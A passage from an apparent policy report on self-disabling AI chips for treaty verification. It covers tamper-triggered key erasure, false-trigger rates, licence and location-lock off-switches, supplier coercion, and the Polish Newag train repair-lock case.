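The signal should also reveal nothing about the owner's work. Anderson recounts an American proposal from the late 1970s, never carried out, to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos. Soviet sensors would have sent signed messages showing whether each silo held a missile, without revealing where the silo was. But some digital signatures include a random number, and the device can hide information in its choice of that number. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify a silo.

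An AI chip's signal could leak details of a training run in the same way. To prevent this, Anderson recommends signature methods with no random element. Johnston's list also keeps extra information out of the signal, because both sides know in advance which number comes next.

### How quickly an agreement has to respond

Erasing the attestation key is enough if the other states can find out and respond before the chips do serious harm. For a forbidden training run, the time available is roughly

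*T* = *O*/(*Nr*)

where *O* is the number of operations in the run, *N* the number of chips and *r* the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. The table assumes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which is realistic for an H100.

| Chips | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
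| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Suppose inspectors take a week to confirm that chips are missing, and governments need three more weeks to agree on a response. By then, a state with 10,000 tampered chips would have almost finished a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or completed less than a tenth of a run of 10<sup>26</sup>. With 100,000 chips, it would have nearly finished the larger run.

However, the state first has to open the chips, and each one goes silent when it loses its key. At the pace assumed earlier for attacks on enclosures (100 workstations, two days per chip), opening 10,000 chips would take 200 days, so the other states would have months of warning before the training run began. Good enclosures therefore make the milder response more useful by lengthening that warning.

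The warning could be much shorter if the state found a way to open each chip in minutes. It would also come too late if a few chips were enough to cause the harm. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a state might need only a few servers to attack another country's computer networks with a model it already had. The attack could be over within hours, before an inspector arrived. An agreement meant to prevent such an attack would need chips that erase their operating keys or destroy their circuits.

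For an agreement that limits large training runs and allows frequent inspections, erasing the attestation key looks like a better starting point than erasing the operating key. It has a treaty precedent, and it could work on existing chips with an added guarantee processor and enclosure. It is also much easier on honest owners. After a false alarm, the owner would have to explain why the chip stopped attesting but could still use it, whereas erasing the operating key would make the chip unusable.

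## How often would chips disable themselves by mistake?

Nobody knows how often chips would disable themselves by mistake. Makers of security modules and payment terminals describe many ways their devices can trigger without an attack, but no manufacturer, operator or standards body appears to publish how often this happens. Attacks would probably be rare, so even a low rate of false triggers would make a disabled chip weak evidence of cheating. Legitimate repairs could cause more false triggers than faulty sensors, because AI servers break down often and many faults require a technician to work inside the machine.

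### Accidents that look like attacks

Payment terminals get the roughest treatment. According to *What happens if my Terminal card reader is tampered with?*, from the payment company Stripe, its card readers lock permanently if somebody shakes them, drops them, gets them wet or tries to break in, and the merchant then has to replace them. WizarPOS's terminals delete all their payment keys after a damaging fall, according to its *Learning Tampered Events*. *Tampered*, a help page from the payment company Adyen, describes the word "tampered" on a terminal's display as a sign of a security breach. But *best practice to maintain the performance of your adyen terminals*, from the software firm Trybe, lists cleaning, swinging and dropping Adyen's terminals as common accidental triggers.

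Security modules usually stay in a rack, so other causes matter more. In the modules that Thales' *Tamper Events* covers, a flat battery leads to decommissioning whatever the customer's settings, while a slight deviation in temperature or voltage only produces a warning. Entrust's *Physical Security* lists abnormal temperature or voltage, sensor failure and, on one model, a low battery as events that erase a module's unprotected secrets. Treating a broken sensor as an attack makes sense because an attacker may have broken it, but it also means that each added sensor is another part whose failure can disable the device.

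Some of these accidents are preventable. IBM's 4769 card gives a low-battery warning when the voltage falls below 2.75 volts, so that the owner can replace the batteries before they run out. The warning helps only while the card is in a working server. A spare AI chip's battery could run down in a warehouse without anyone noticing.

Routine servicing can also trigger a tamper response. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* says a technician can safely clean the air filter in front of an appliance's fans, but opening the panel behind the filter counts as tampering. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* says a technician who removes a fan tray with the mains power disconnected has one hour to install a new one.

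AI chips would add a lot of heat, which can shift the readings from PUF covers. These covers derive a key from their own electrical properties. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* reports that warming from 20°C to 60°C shifted some readings by up to 1,500 units, far more than the ordinary measurement noise of about 129 units.

False triggers were a serious enough problem for the payment company Square to patent a remedy. In *Tamper detection system*, Wade and Hafemann (2018) list handling, temperature, humidity and pressure as possible causes of what they call false tamper positives. They do not give a rate. Manufacturers probably know how many triggered devices customers return, but they may not know how many of those had been tampered with.

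Measuring the rate for AI chips would take a large trial. If a group of devices runs for *n* device-years without a false trigger, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% a year would take 3,000 sealed chips running for a year with no false triggers. The radio-sensing experiment on a Dell server ran for ten days without a false alarm, which by the same rule is compatible with up to about 110 false alarms a year.

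### Why most dead chips might be innocent

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, each in its own enclosure, and 0.1% of them trigger falsely each year. Somebody attacks ten chips, and the sensors detect 99% of attacks. The share of triggers that are real is

*Ad*/(*Ad* + *Nf*)

where *A* is the number of attacked chips, *d* the chance of detecting an attack, *N* the number of chips in the fleet and *f* the false-trigger rate. There are 9.9 real triggers on average and 100 false ones, so only 9% are real. A government that treated every dead chip as proof of cheating would be wrong about ten times in eleven.

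The answer depends heavily on the rate that nobody has measured:

| False triggers per chip per year | False triggers in the fleet | Real triggers | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

The total number of triggers wouldn't reveal such a small attack. If false triggers are independent and average 100 a year, the total will often vary by ten or more by chance. An attack on 1,000 chips would be obvious, because the total would rise to about 1,090. If both sides had agreed on the normal rate beforehand, inspectors could detect large-scale cheating from the total while knowing very little about any particular chip.

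Examining the disabled chips would help much more. Suppose inspectors find signs of a break-in on 95% of the attacked chips and 1% of the others. They would flag about nine attacked chips and one that wasn't attacked, so they would be right about roughly 90% of the chips they flagged. A trigger would justify an inspection, and any accusation could wait until the inspection was finished.

When an enclosure holds several chips, one trigger disables them all. The number of chips a country loses depends on whether larger enclosures trigger more often. The rate might stay at 0.1% per enclosure if most false triggers came from a single battery or control circuit. It might rise with the number of chips if most false triggers came from the mesh and sensors, because a larger enclosure needs more of both.

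| Chips per enclosure | Enclosures | False triggers and chips lost, if the rate is 0.1% per enclosure | False triggers and chips lost, if each chip adds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 triggers, 100 chips | 100 triggers, 100 chips |
| 8 | 12,500 | 12.5 triggers, 100 chips | 100 triggers, 800 chips |
| 72 | 1,389 | 1.4 triggers, 100 chips | 97 triggers, 7,000 chips |

If the rate of false triggers per enclosure stays the same, the owner loses the same number of chips on average, but loses them 72 at a time. Each trigger is also better evidence of tampering. If somebody attacked ten 72-chip enclosures, attacks would cause about 88% of the triggers. But if every chip adds to the risk of a false trigger, the owner would lose 7% of the fleet each year, much more than with smaller enclosures.

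### How often would honest owners need to open the enclosure?

The newest large-scale failure figures come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of these interruptions. Meta's older Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026), or about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day with eight GPUs per server, so Meta's servers seem to have become more reliable.

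Clusters have grown, however. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. This is higher than we would expect from scaling up the smaller job's rate, so neither rate can be used to estimate the other. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower estimate of one failure every 30 minutes. At 80 failures a day, the 100 false triggers in the example would add only about 0.3% to the year's total.

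Most failures don't require anyone to open a server. In *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a cluster of 128 second-hand GPUs had 58 incidents in a year, and only eight (14%) required a replacement part. Restarting a service or a server usually fixed the rest. If 14% of the failures in a 100,000-GPU cluster needed a new part, technicians would replace about 4,000 parts a year. Scaling the small cluster's eight replacements up to 100,000 GPUs gives about 6,250.

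Technicians would have to open each sealed tray of eight GPUs once every two or three years, and each sealed rack of 72 GPUs three to five times a year. These estimates are rough because they rely on a small cluster of old GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM figure for hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, which suggests a similar range if it refers to servers.

The estimates also leave out faults that a technician can fix by unplugging a part and plugging it back in. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works for many failures at Google, where each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. Replugging a part is quick on an open server, but on a sealed tray it would require breaking the enclosure.

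An enclosure around each chip would largely avoid the problem. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, faults in the GPU's processor or memory caused just under a third of the interruptions. These parts are in one package, which technicians would normally replace as a unit anyway. The other causes included network cables, storage drives and software, all outside a chip-level enclosure.

Sealing a whole server might make some failures rarer. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed for two years. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) report in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that under 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. One explanation is that the capsule contained dry nitrogen and nobody could knock a cable loose. But the capsule had no GPUs, and a large GPU cluster needs people to clean and reseat its optical connections.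 Microsoft ended the project in 2024, and many observers blamed the difficulty of servicing sealed hardware.

### Triggering chips on purpose

A saboteur could disable a rival's chips by triggering their tamper sensors. This would be easy for someone with physical access and a drill, but that person could also smash the chips. The tamper response gives saboteurs a new ability only if they can trigger it from a distance or on many chips at once.

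Someone who broke into a data centre's cooling controls over the network could overheat a whole hall. If the chips erased their keys at a temperature the hall could reach, the saboteur could disable them remotely. The erasure limit should therefore be well above any temperature that a cooling failure could cause, and the chips should turn themselves off, with their keys intact, before reaching that limit.

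Sound can also disrupt equipment without anyone opening it. Teague and colleagues describe experiments in which underwater speakers playing at about 5 kilohertz disturbed hard drives enough to knock servers out of a storage system within minutes. A tamper sensor that responds to vibration could have a similar weakness. Power faults could also affect the voltage sensors of many chips at once. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from an AI developer, attributes most of one group of server failures to such faults.

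A fault in the sensing logic would be the most dangerous, because every chip of the same design would have it. Meta had a milder version of this problem when a firmware bug made a growing number of its storage drives read-only. If a similar bug affected tamper sensors, an outsider who discovered what triggered it might disable an entire fleet. Chips could also fail together without an attack, and an average false-trigger rate can hide this risk. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, a rate of 0.1% a year could mean 100 disabled chips every year, or all 100,000 disabled at once every thousand years on average.

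Petrie and Aarne suggest using guarantee processors from several manufacturers so that no single manufacturer has to be trusted, but they note that one compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the chip. The chip's owner could also misuse false triggers. For example, a state could make ten real attacks much harder to pick out by overheating 1,000 of its own chips.

### Fewer false triggers, weaker protection

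One remedy is to require several sensors to agree. Suppose a chip has three, each of which detects 90% of attacks and triggers falsely at a rate of 0.1% a year. If they are independent, a fleet of 100,000 chips with ten attacks would have these results:

| Rule for triggering | False triggers a year | Attacks missed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 100 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 300 | 0.01 |
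| Any two of three | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.0001 | 2.7 |

The two-of-three rule does better than a single sensor on both counts, but real sensors aren't fully independent. If one in twenty of their false triggers had a cause that affected all three, such as heat, the rule would produce about five false triggers a year. A careful attacker might also disturb only one sensor, which the rule would ignore. Voting is therefore safest among sensors that measure the same thing in the same place. A broken mesh, for example, should trigger the response without confirmation from a temperature sensor. Petrie and Aarne favour a network of sensors that can each trigger independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the response at a single point. This design catches the most attacks but also causes more false triggers.

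Another remedy is to adjust the sensors' limits to their surroundings. Wade and Hafemann's card reader tracks how its readings change with the weather, compares them with those of nearby card readers and sets new limits. This makes sense in a shop, where a thief is unlikely to control the climate. But the owner of an AI data centre controls the temperature there, and could warm a hall gradually until readings that should have disabled the chips fell within the new limits.

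Graded responses are more promising. One of Thales' USB modules shuts down at about 0°C or 70°C. An AI chip could similarly pause when a reading is ambiguous and erase its keys only if the mesh breaks. But a paused chip still holds its keys, so its sensors have to keep working during the pause, and an attacker has more time to try to get past them.

A short delay would filter out brief disturbances, since the chip could measure again before responding. Petrie and Aarne expect active sensors to respond within about a millisecond. A drill moving at one millimetre per second would advance a thousandth of a millimetre in that time. If the chip waited a second, the drill would advance a millimetre, which might be enough to reach a wire. A voltage attack can be over in microseconds, so any noticeable delay would be too long.

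For planned repairs, the two sides could open enclosures together. The chips would first erase their keys, and a technician would make the repair while inspectors watched. The inspectors would then check the hardware, fit a new enclosure and have new keys installed. At the rates estimated above, a fleet of 100,000 chips in eight-chip trays would need 11 to 17 openings a day. Inspectors could instead come every three months, but 8–13% of the trays might be waiting for repair by each visit.

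Large clusters can tolerate losses of about this size if they have enough spare hardware. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of 144 racks with 64 chips each. It can run four large jobs on 128 racks and keep the other 16, or 11%, as spares. Optical switches route data around a failed rack. Meta also keeps some GPUs on standby, and its newer training method lets most of a job continue while the affected part restarts. Spare capacity doesn't weaken the tamper response, but keeping 11% of a $3 billion fleet as spares would cost $330 million.

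New keys could restore a chip disabled by mistake, unless the tamper response had destroyed its circuits. Among existing devices, Stripe's card readers can't recover, while the owner of a WizarPOS terminal sends the manufacturer a file from the device and asks for help. Thales' *tamper events* describes some older modules that can be set to wait for a recovery secret kept outside the module.

If replacing the keys took four weeks, the owner would lose about eight chip-years of computing to 100 false triggers a year, instead of losing 100 chips. But somebody might have secretly modified the chip, which is also Smith and Weingart's objection to reviving erased cards. Replacing the enclosure wouldn't remove a modification made inside it. The safest policy would be to scrap any chip whose trigger the inspectors couldn't explain. If they allowed recovery, the owner would depend on whoever issued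 the new keys.

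## Does removing the remote command remove the power to coerce?

In an ideal design, removing the remote command removes the supplier's power to use the chip as leverage in later disputes. Tampering with the chip would disable it, but refusing some other demand would not. This holds only if no outsider has another way to disable the chip at will. Licences and location checks can give an outsider that power without anyone sending a command.

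### The objections to remote disablement

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export restrictions. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume selling it to China. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

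Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities had urged a range of companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The authorities may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chipmakers. Claims from unnamed experts are also weak evidence that anyone can switch off an H20. Still, the episode suggests that even a suspected off-switch can make chips harder to sell.

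In August 2025, Nvidia published its general case against kill switches, pointing out that its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It compared a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case it decides the customer shouldn't be driving. It also called kill switches a gift to hackers and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia has a commercial interest here, because foreign customers may not buy chips that Washington can turn off.

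Critics who don't sell chips have similar concerns. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a warning by the researcher Lennart Heim that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using the chips. It also cites an argument that governments could use hardware controls to shut down computing they find inconvenient. Ansari objects that remote disablement concentrates geopolitical leverage, and adds that researchers have suggested sharing the authority to disable chips among several jurisdictions but have not worked out the details.

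Nvidia's statement combines two dangers that need different remedies. The car dealership legitimately holds the remote control and might abuse it, whereas a hacker would have to steal it. Better security protects the owner against the hacker, but even if no hacker could reach the kill switch, its legitimate controller could still use it to make threats, and importing governments worry mainly about those threats.

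### What a supplier needs in order to coerce

Coercion is a threat to harm a victim unless they comply, so if it succeeds, the threat doesn't have to be carried out. Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* contrasts coercion with brute force, which takes or destroys something without needing the victim's cooperation. A threat can coerce only if the victim knows what the other side wants, expects to be harmed for refusing, and can avoid the harm by giving in.

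A supplier that wanted to use chips in this way during a dispute would need four things:

- **Choice of moment.** It could threaten to stop the chips during trade talks or a military crisis, when the owner needs them most.
- **Choice of target.** It could stop one country's chips and leave its allies' chips running.
- **Choice of demand.** It could ask for something unrelated to the chips, such as lower tariffs.
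- **Ability to hold back.** It could keep the chips running if the owner gave in.

Schelling's account directly requires the ability to hold back. The other three abilities make the threat useful in disputes unrelated to how the owner treats the chip.

A simple formula shows why holding back matters. Suppose meeting the demand would cost the owner *C*, and losing the chips would cost *L*. The owner expects to lose them with probability *p* after refusing and *q* after complying. Giving in is worthwhile only if

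*C* < (*p* − *q*)*L*

For example, suppose the chips are worth $3 billion to the owner, who sees a 60% chance of losing them after refusing a demand and a 10% chance (*q*) after complying. The owner should accept any demand that costs less than $1.5 billion. If the owner thinks the supplier may well disable the chips anyway, and so raises *q* to 50%, the limit falls to $300 million. A supplier with a powerful off-switch may therefore gain little from it if owners don't trust its promise to leave the chips running when they comply.

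### The argument for a local trigger

In the ideal design, the chip disables itself only when it detects tampering. The designers fix this rule before the sale and publish it, and nobody can change it afterwards. The argument that such a chip gives its supplier no leverage has four premises:

1. A supplier can use the chip to coerce its owner only if refusing a demand makes losing the chip more likely than accepting it would.
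2. The chip disables itself only when it detects tampering.
3. After delivery, the supplier can't change the rule or set off the sensors from outside.
4. The owner knows all this.

Suppose the supplier demands lower tariffs. Neither accepting nor refusing involves tampering, so the chip is equally likely to survive either way. In the formula, *p* equals *q*, so the owner has no reason to accept a demand it would otherwise refuse. False triggers don't change this, because they are equally likely whether or not the owner complies.

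The fourth premise is necessary because an owner who suspected a hidden off-switch might give in to a threat the supplier couldn't carry out. The H20 had no documented off-switch, but China's regulator still asked Nvidia for explanations and supporting material. A real design might not meet this premise or the others, for instance because the chip accepts firmware updates.

Even with the ideal chip, the owner faces one threat, which is losing the chip by tampering with it. The owner expects this harm and can avoid it, so it fits Schelling's description of coercion. With the detection and false-trigger rates assumed earlier (99% and 0.1%), tampering would raise the chance of losing the chip by almost 99 percentage points. The threat therefore strongly deters tampering, but the supplier can't use it to demand anything else.

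Without a remote command, the supplier can't choose when to disable a chip, because tampering triggers the response. It can't single out an owner, because the same rule applies to everyone, and the only demand it can enforce is that owners not tamper. Whether it can still hold back is less clear-cut. An owner who leaves the chip alone keeps a working chip, but the supplier can't offer this as a reward because it doesn't decide whether the chip keeps working.

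In the ideal design, removing the remote command does remove the supplier's power to coerce the owner over other matters. It also prevents a thief from stopping many chips with one stolen key. If 100,000 chips accept stop orders signed with the same key, anyone who steals it can send a valid order to all of them, but the ideal chip has no circuit that could act on such an order. An attacker would have to disturb the sensors in each enclosure, and getting to one would not help with the next. Real chips would also need protection against shared faults and overheated data halls, which could trigger many of them at once.

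### When silence does the work of a command

A licensed chip can also stop without receiving an order, but its supplier can still do everything coercion requires: choose which renewal to refuse, refuse one customer but not another, make any demand, and renew the licence if the customer gives in.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version of such a chip with thousands of small security blocks, each controlling some operation the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. To renew its permission, a block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, usually through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

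The blocks are independent so that an attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. This independence protects the licence system from the owner, but the chip still stops if one issuer refuses to sign, however many blocks it has. Petrie leaves open who should issue the licences, and mentions domestic regulators and members of an international agreement as possibilities.

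Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline or in an unknown place. A licence therefore gives a supplier more leverage than a stop order. In Petrie's design, the allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so the owner would need new licences immediately after a power cut, even if the issuer had renewed them that morning.

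The issuer might not be able to target a particular owner precisely, because the random number in Petrie's main design doesn't prove which chip produced it. An owner refused licences might be able to get them through a front company, although an issuer could notice a customer asking for more licences than its known chips needed.

Using licenses instead of stop orders also changes what a thief can do with a copied key, from turning chips off to keeping them running.

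| Event | Chips that obey stop orders | Chips that need licences |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can stop the chips | The thief can keep chips running without permission |
| Somebody destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can stop the chips | The chips stop when their licences run out |
| Somebody cuts the network connection | The chips keep running | The chips stop unless licences arrive another way |

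Petrie suggests keeping backup copies of the licensing keys in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences could last several days to allow time to restore a broken connection, and in an emergency somebody could deliver new ones on a storage device. These precautions protect owners from accidents and sabotage, but they don't help if the issuer decides not to sign new licences.

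Some licences cover an amount of work instead of a period of time. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip shuts down or slows down after a set number of operations. This gives the owner a little room to resist. At the H100's realistic speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a licence for 10<sup>21</sup> operations would last about 29 days. An owner who expected to be refused a new licence could run only the most important quarter of the work and make the current one last almost four months.

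Licences are also closer to deployment than enclosures that sense tampering. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year if the chips have verified firmware, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. The H100 appears to have all three. A policy that required only that chips stop "without a remote command" might therefore produce licensed chips, which would give the licence issuer all the leverage that the phrase seems to rule out.

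Sharing the authority to issue licences can reduce that leverage, but the result depends on how many approvals a chip needs. If *n* governments can sign and a chip needs *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 governments have to refuse before the chip stops. With five governments:

| Signatures a chip needs | Governments that must refuse to stop it | Keys a thief must steal to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
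| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring all five signatures lets any one government stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest instead that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough. An owner that could rely on one of those states would then be safe from coercion by the others. But that state could also keep the chips running after a real violation, so this protection would weaken enforcement.

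### Location locks and expiry dates

A location lock gives leverage to whoever runs the landmark servers. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require new AI chips to prove their location securely in order to function. If the supplier's government ran the landmarks, it could switch them off during a dispute, stopping the chips that relied on them, and switch them back on once the other side gave in.

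The operator can't choose targets as precisely as with a licence. Aarne and Petrie note that the operator could decide where chips work, but not which individual devices work. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a landmark that required a reply within five milliseconds could serve chips up to 750 kilometres away, or less in practice because signals in cables are slower. Switching off the landmark might stop chips in hospitals, universities and friendly companies as well as the intended target. This makes the threat more damaging for the supplier, but a government under pressure might find it more frightening. The lock also has to keep the operator from learning which chip sent a request, or the operator could ignore requests from particular owners.

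A host country could run the landmarks itself, which would remove the supplier's leverage. But then the supplier would have to trust the host not to help chips fake their positions.

By contrast, a fixed expiry date that nobody can extend gives the supplier nothing to threaten the buyer with once the buyer has accepted the terms. Suppose every chip stops permanently five years after manufacture. The supplier can't bring the date forward to punish a refusal or delay it to reward compliance, so in the formula *p* and *q* are both zero before the expiry date and both 100% on it. But if the supplier can extend the date, it becomes a licence with a long renewal period.

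Expiry dates still make owners dependent in another way. A country whose chips will all stop next year needs replacements, and the supplier can demand a high price for them. That leverage comes from the market for new chips, and ordinary wear and obsolescence produce a weaker form of it. An expiry date also needs a clock that the owner can't set back. A limit on the total number of operations a chip can perform would avoid the need for a clock, and owners could decide how quickly to use them up.

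### Nuclear weapons on allied airfields

The United States faced a related problem when it kept nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. The physicist Harold Agnew visited a German airfield where an American sentry with a carbine guarded American bombs hung under allied aircraft. The sentry said he would shoot a pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

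Permissive action links were a better solution. These coded locks prevent people from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code, so the United States could leave a weapon on an ally's airfield and keep the code. Later weapons also have the penalty mechanisms described earlier, which protect against tampering.

The tamper protection responds locally, without any message, and by itself gives nobody leverage over the ally. The lock does give leverage, because the United States can decide in each crisis whether to release the code. But this remote control would be much less effective if a competent technician could bypass the lock in an afternoon, so it depends on the tamper protection.

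An AI chip could combine a tamper response with a licence system in the same way. If the enclosure protects the licence system, opening it to escape the licence destroys the chip, so the owner has to deal with the issuer. The supplier could truthfully say that the tamper response needs no remote command, even though it protects a mechanism that depends on the supplier's permission. A claim that a chip can't be used to coerce therefore has to cover the whole device.

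The comparison has limits. The weapons belonged to the United States, and everyone expected them to stay locked unless there was a war. An AI chip belongs to its buyer and has to work every day, so withholding permission would do immediate economic harm.

| Design | Choice of moment | Choice of target | Unrelated demands | Ability to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
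| Licence | At each renewal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location lock run by the supplier | Yes | By area | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed expiry date | No | No | No | No |
| Permissive action link | When the ally needs the code | Yes | Yes | Yes, by releasing the code |
| Ideal tamper trigger | No | No | No | Only for owners who don't tamper, and not at the supplier's discretion |

### The case for keeping a command

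A chip that responds only to tampering can't respond to violations that don't involve it. CNAS gives two examples in which the hardware may be intact: the owner acquired the chip in breach of export controls, or the user refuses to take part in a legally required check. A smuggled chip with an ideal tamper trigger would run at full speed for its new owner, whereas a chip that needs a renewable license would stop at the next renewal.

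Designers could add more local rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could detect every dangerous computation from the information it can check. Whether a use is malicious often depends on what people do with the results. States may also hide chips and report them lost. Refusing licences to missing chips would reassure the other parties that nobody was using them.

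The strongest argument concerns dangers that nobody foresaw when the chips were made. Petrie gives the example of a leading AI company discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making biological weapons. Governments might then want to stop that kind of development within days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licences as a pause button that lets governments or an international body halt large-scale AI development after the chips are in use. With 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about a month, so licences lasting a few days could interrupt it. A tamper trigger would not stop the run, because the owner would not have tampered with the chips.

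A remote command is also easier to reverse than a local trigger. An issuer who wrongly refuses a licence can grant it the next day, but once a local trigger has erased the operating key, nobody can undo the erasure. The supplier can't make an exception in an emergency, even if it and the owner both want the chip to keep running.

A command could slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a full kill switch too drastic, because it would disrupt harmless work on the same system, and proposes hardware that can slow AI calculations by varying amounts. This would do less harm to honest owners, but it would also be a more flexible tool for coercion. Schelling observes that people often communicate their power to hurt by using some of it. A supplier could do this by slowing a country's chips by 10% as a warning and threatening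 to slow them further.

In some proposals, such leverage is a benefit. Aarne and Petrie discuss an arrangement in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. This veto is meant to help states that are behind in AI persuade the leaders to slow down or share technology, and they don't expect states to use it regularly. If both sides depend on each other's licences, neither can threaten the other without risking retaliation. But a country with few chips has less to lose, so the leverage might not be equal.

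A remote command can be useful for these reasons, but that doesn't make it less coercive. An authority that can stop intact chips in response to an unforeseen danger can also stop them to win an unrelated dispute. States could instead use tamper triggers against tampering and rely on inspections, sanctions and export bans for other violations. That would be slower, but no state could remotely switch off another's chips. The case for a command is strongest where a violation could do serious harm before those measures took effect.

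## How could a self-disabling chip still give its supplier leverage, and what would limit it?

A chip with no stop command, licence or location lock could still give its supplier leverage. The supplier might count ordinary repairs as tampering, change the trigger in a firmware update, or be the only party able to revive a disabled chip. The supplier might also have hidden a second trigger in the circuits, or could add a new rule after the sale and rely on the seal to stop the owner from removing that rule. Sharing control among several states would weaken most of this leverage, but it would also let some of them obstruct the others.

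### When repairs count as tampering

The maker will define what counts as tampering unless an agreement says otherwise. If the definition covers repairs by other companies, owners have to buy repairs from the maker or risk the chip disabling itself.

A dispute of this kind broke out on Poland's railways. SPS, an independent workshop, had won a contract to service 11 trains for about $5.5 million, bidding about $750,000 less than their Polish manufacturer, Newag. In spring 2022, SPS finished a major service of one of them, an Impuls. The train's computer reported that everything was fine, but the train wouldn't move. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), a second train failed in the same way, and nothing in some 20,000 pages of maintenance instructions explained why. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who copied the software from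 the trains' computers and analysed it.

The researchers analysed 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24 of them. Some trains had code containing map coordinates for several workshops that could compete with Newag for repairs. This code disabled a train that spent ten days at one of them. The coordinates also covered Newag's own workshop, but there the lock needed a separate setting, which the researchers took to be for testing. Other code checked the serial number of a certain part and locked the train if the part had been replaced. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* reports that standing still for 21 days could also lock a train.

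In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), Newag denies ever introducing anything meant to cause breakdowns or obstruct competitors' servicing. It says that servicing makes up only about 5% of its business and that breakdowns hurt its sales, and it attributes anomalies to unauthorised interference. Its spokesperson had hinted that the researchers might have caused the problem. But Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, reports that Newag's lawsuit against SPS and the researchers states that they installed no modified software. They had only changed stored settings. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy. The evidence that the locks existed is therefore strong, but it does not by itself establish who wrote them.

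The authorities were slow to act. Newag says the competition office declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the matter a contractual dispute. The rail regulator's spokesperson told Radio Kraków that the trains met European requirements and that servicing was a matter for the purchase contract (*Nie cichnie afera wokół firmy NEWAG*). After the findings became public, antitrust and law enforcement authorities took up the case, according to Rollingstock's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*. In March 2024, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began to examine technical measures that Newag might have used in 17 trains for one region (*Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*). Newag is suing the workshop and the researchers, demanding almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million) for copyright infringement, and the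 first hearing took place in August 2024. The suit also alleges defamation, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024).

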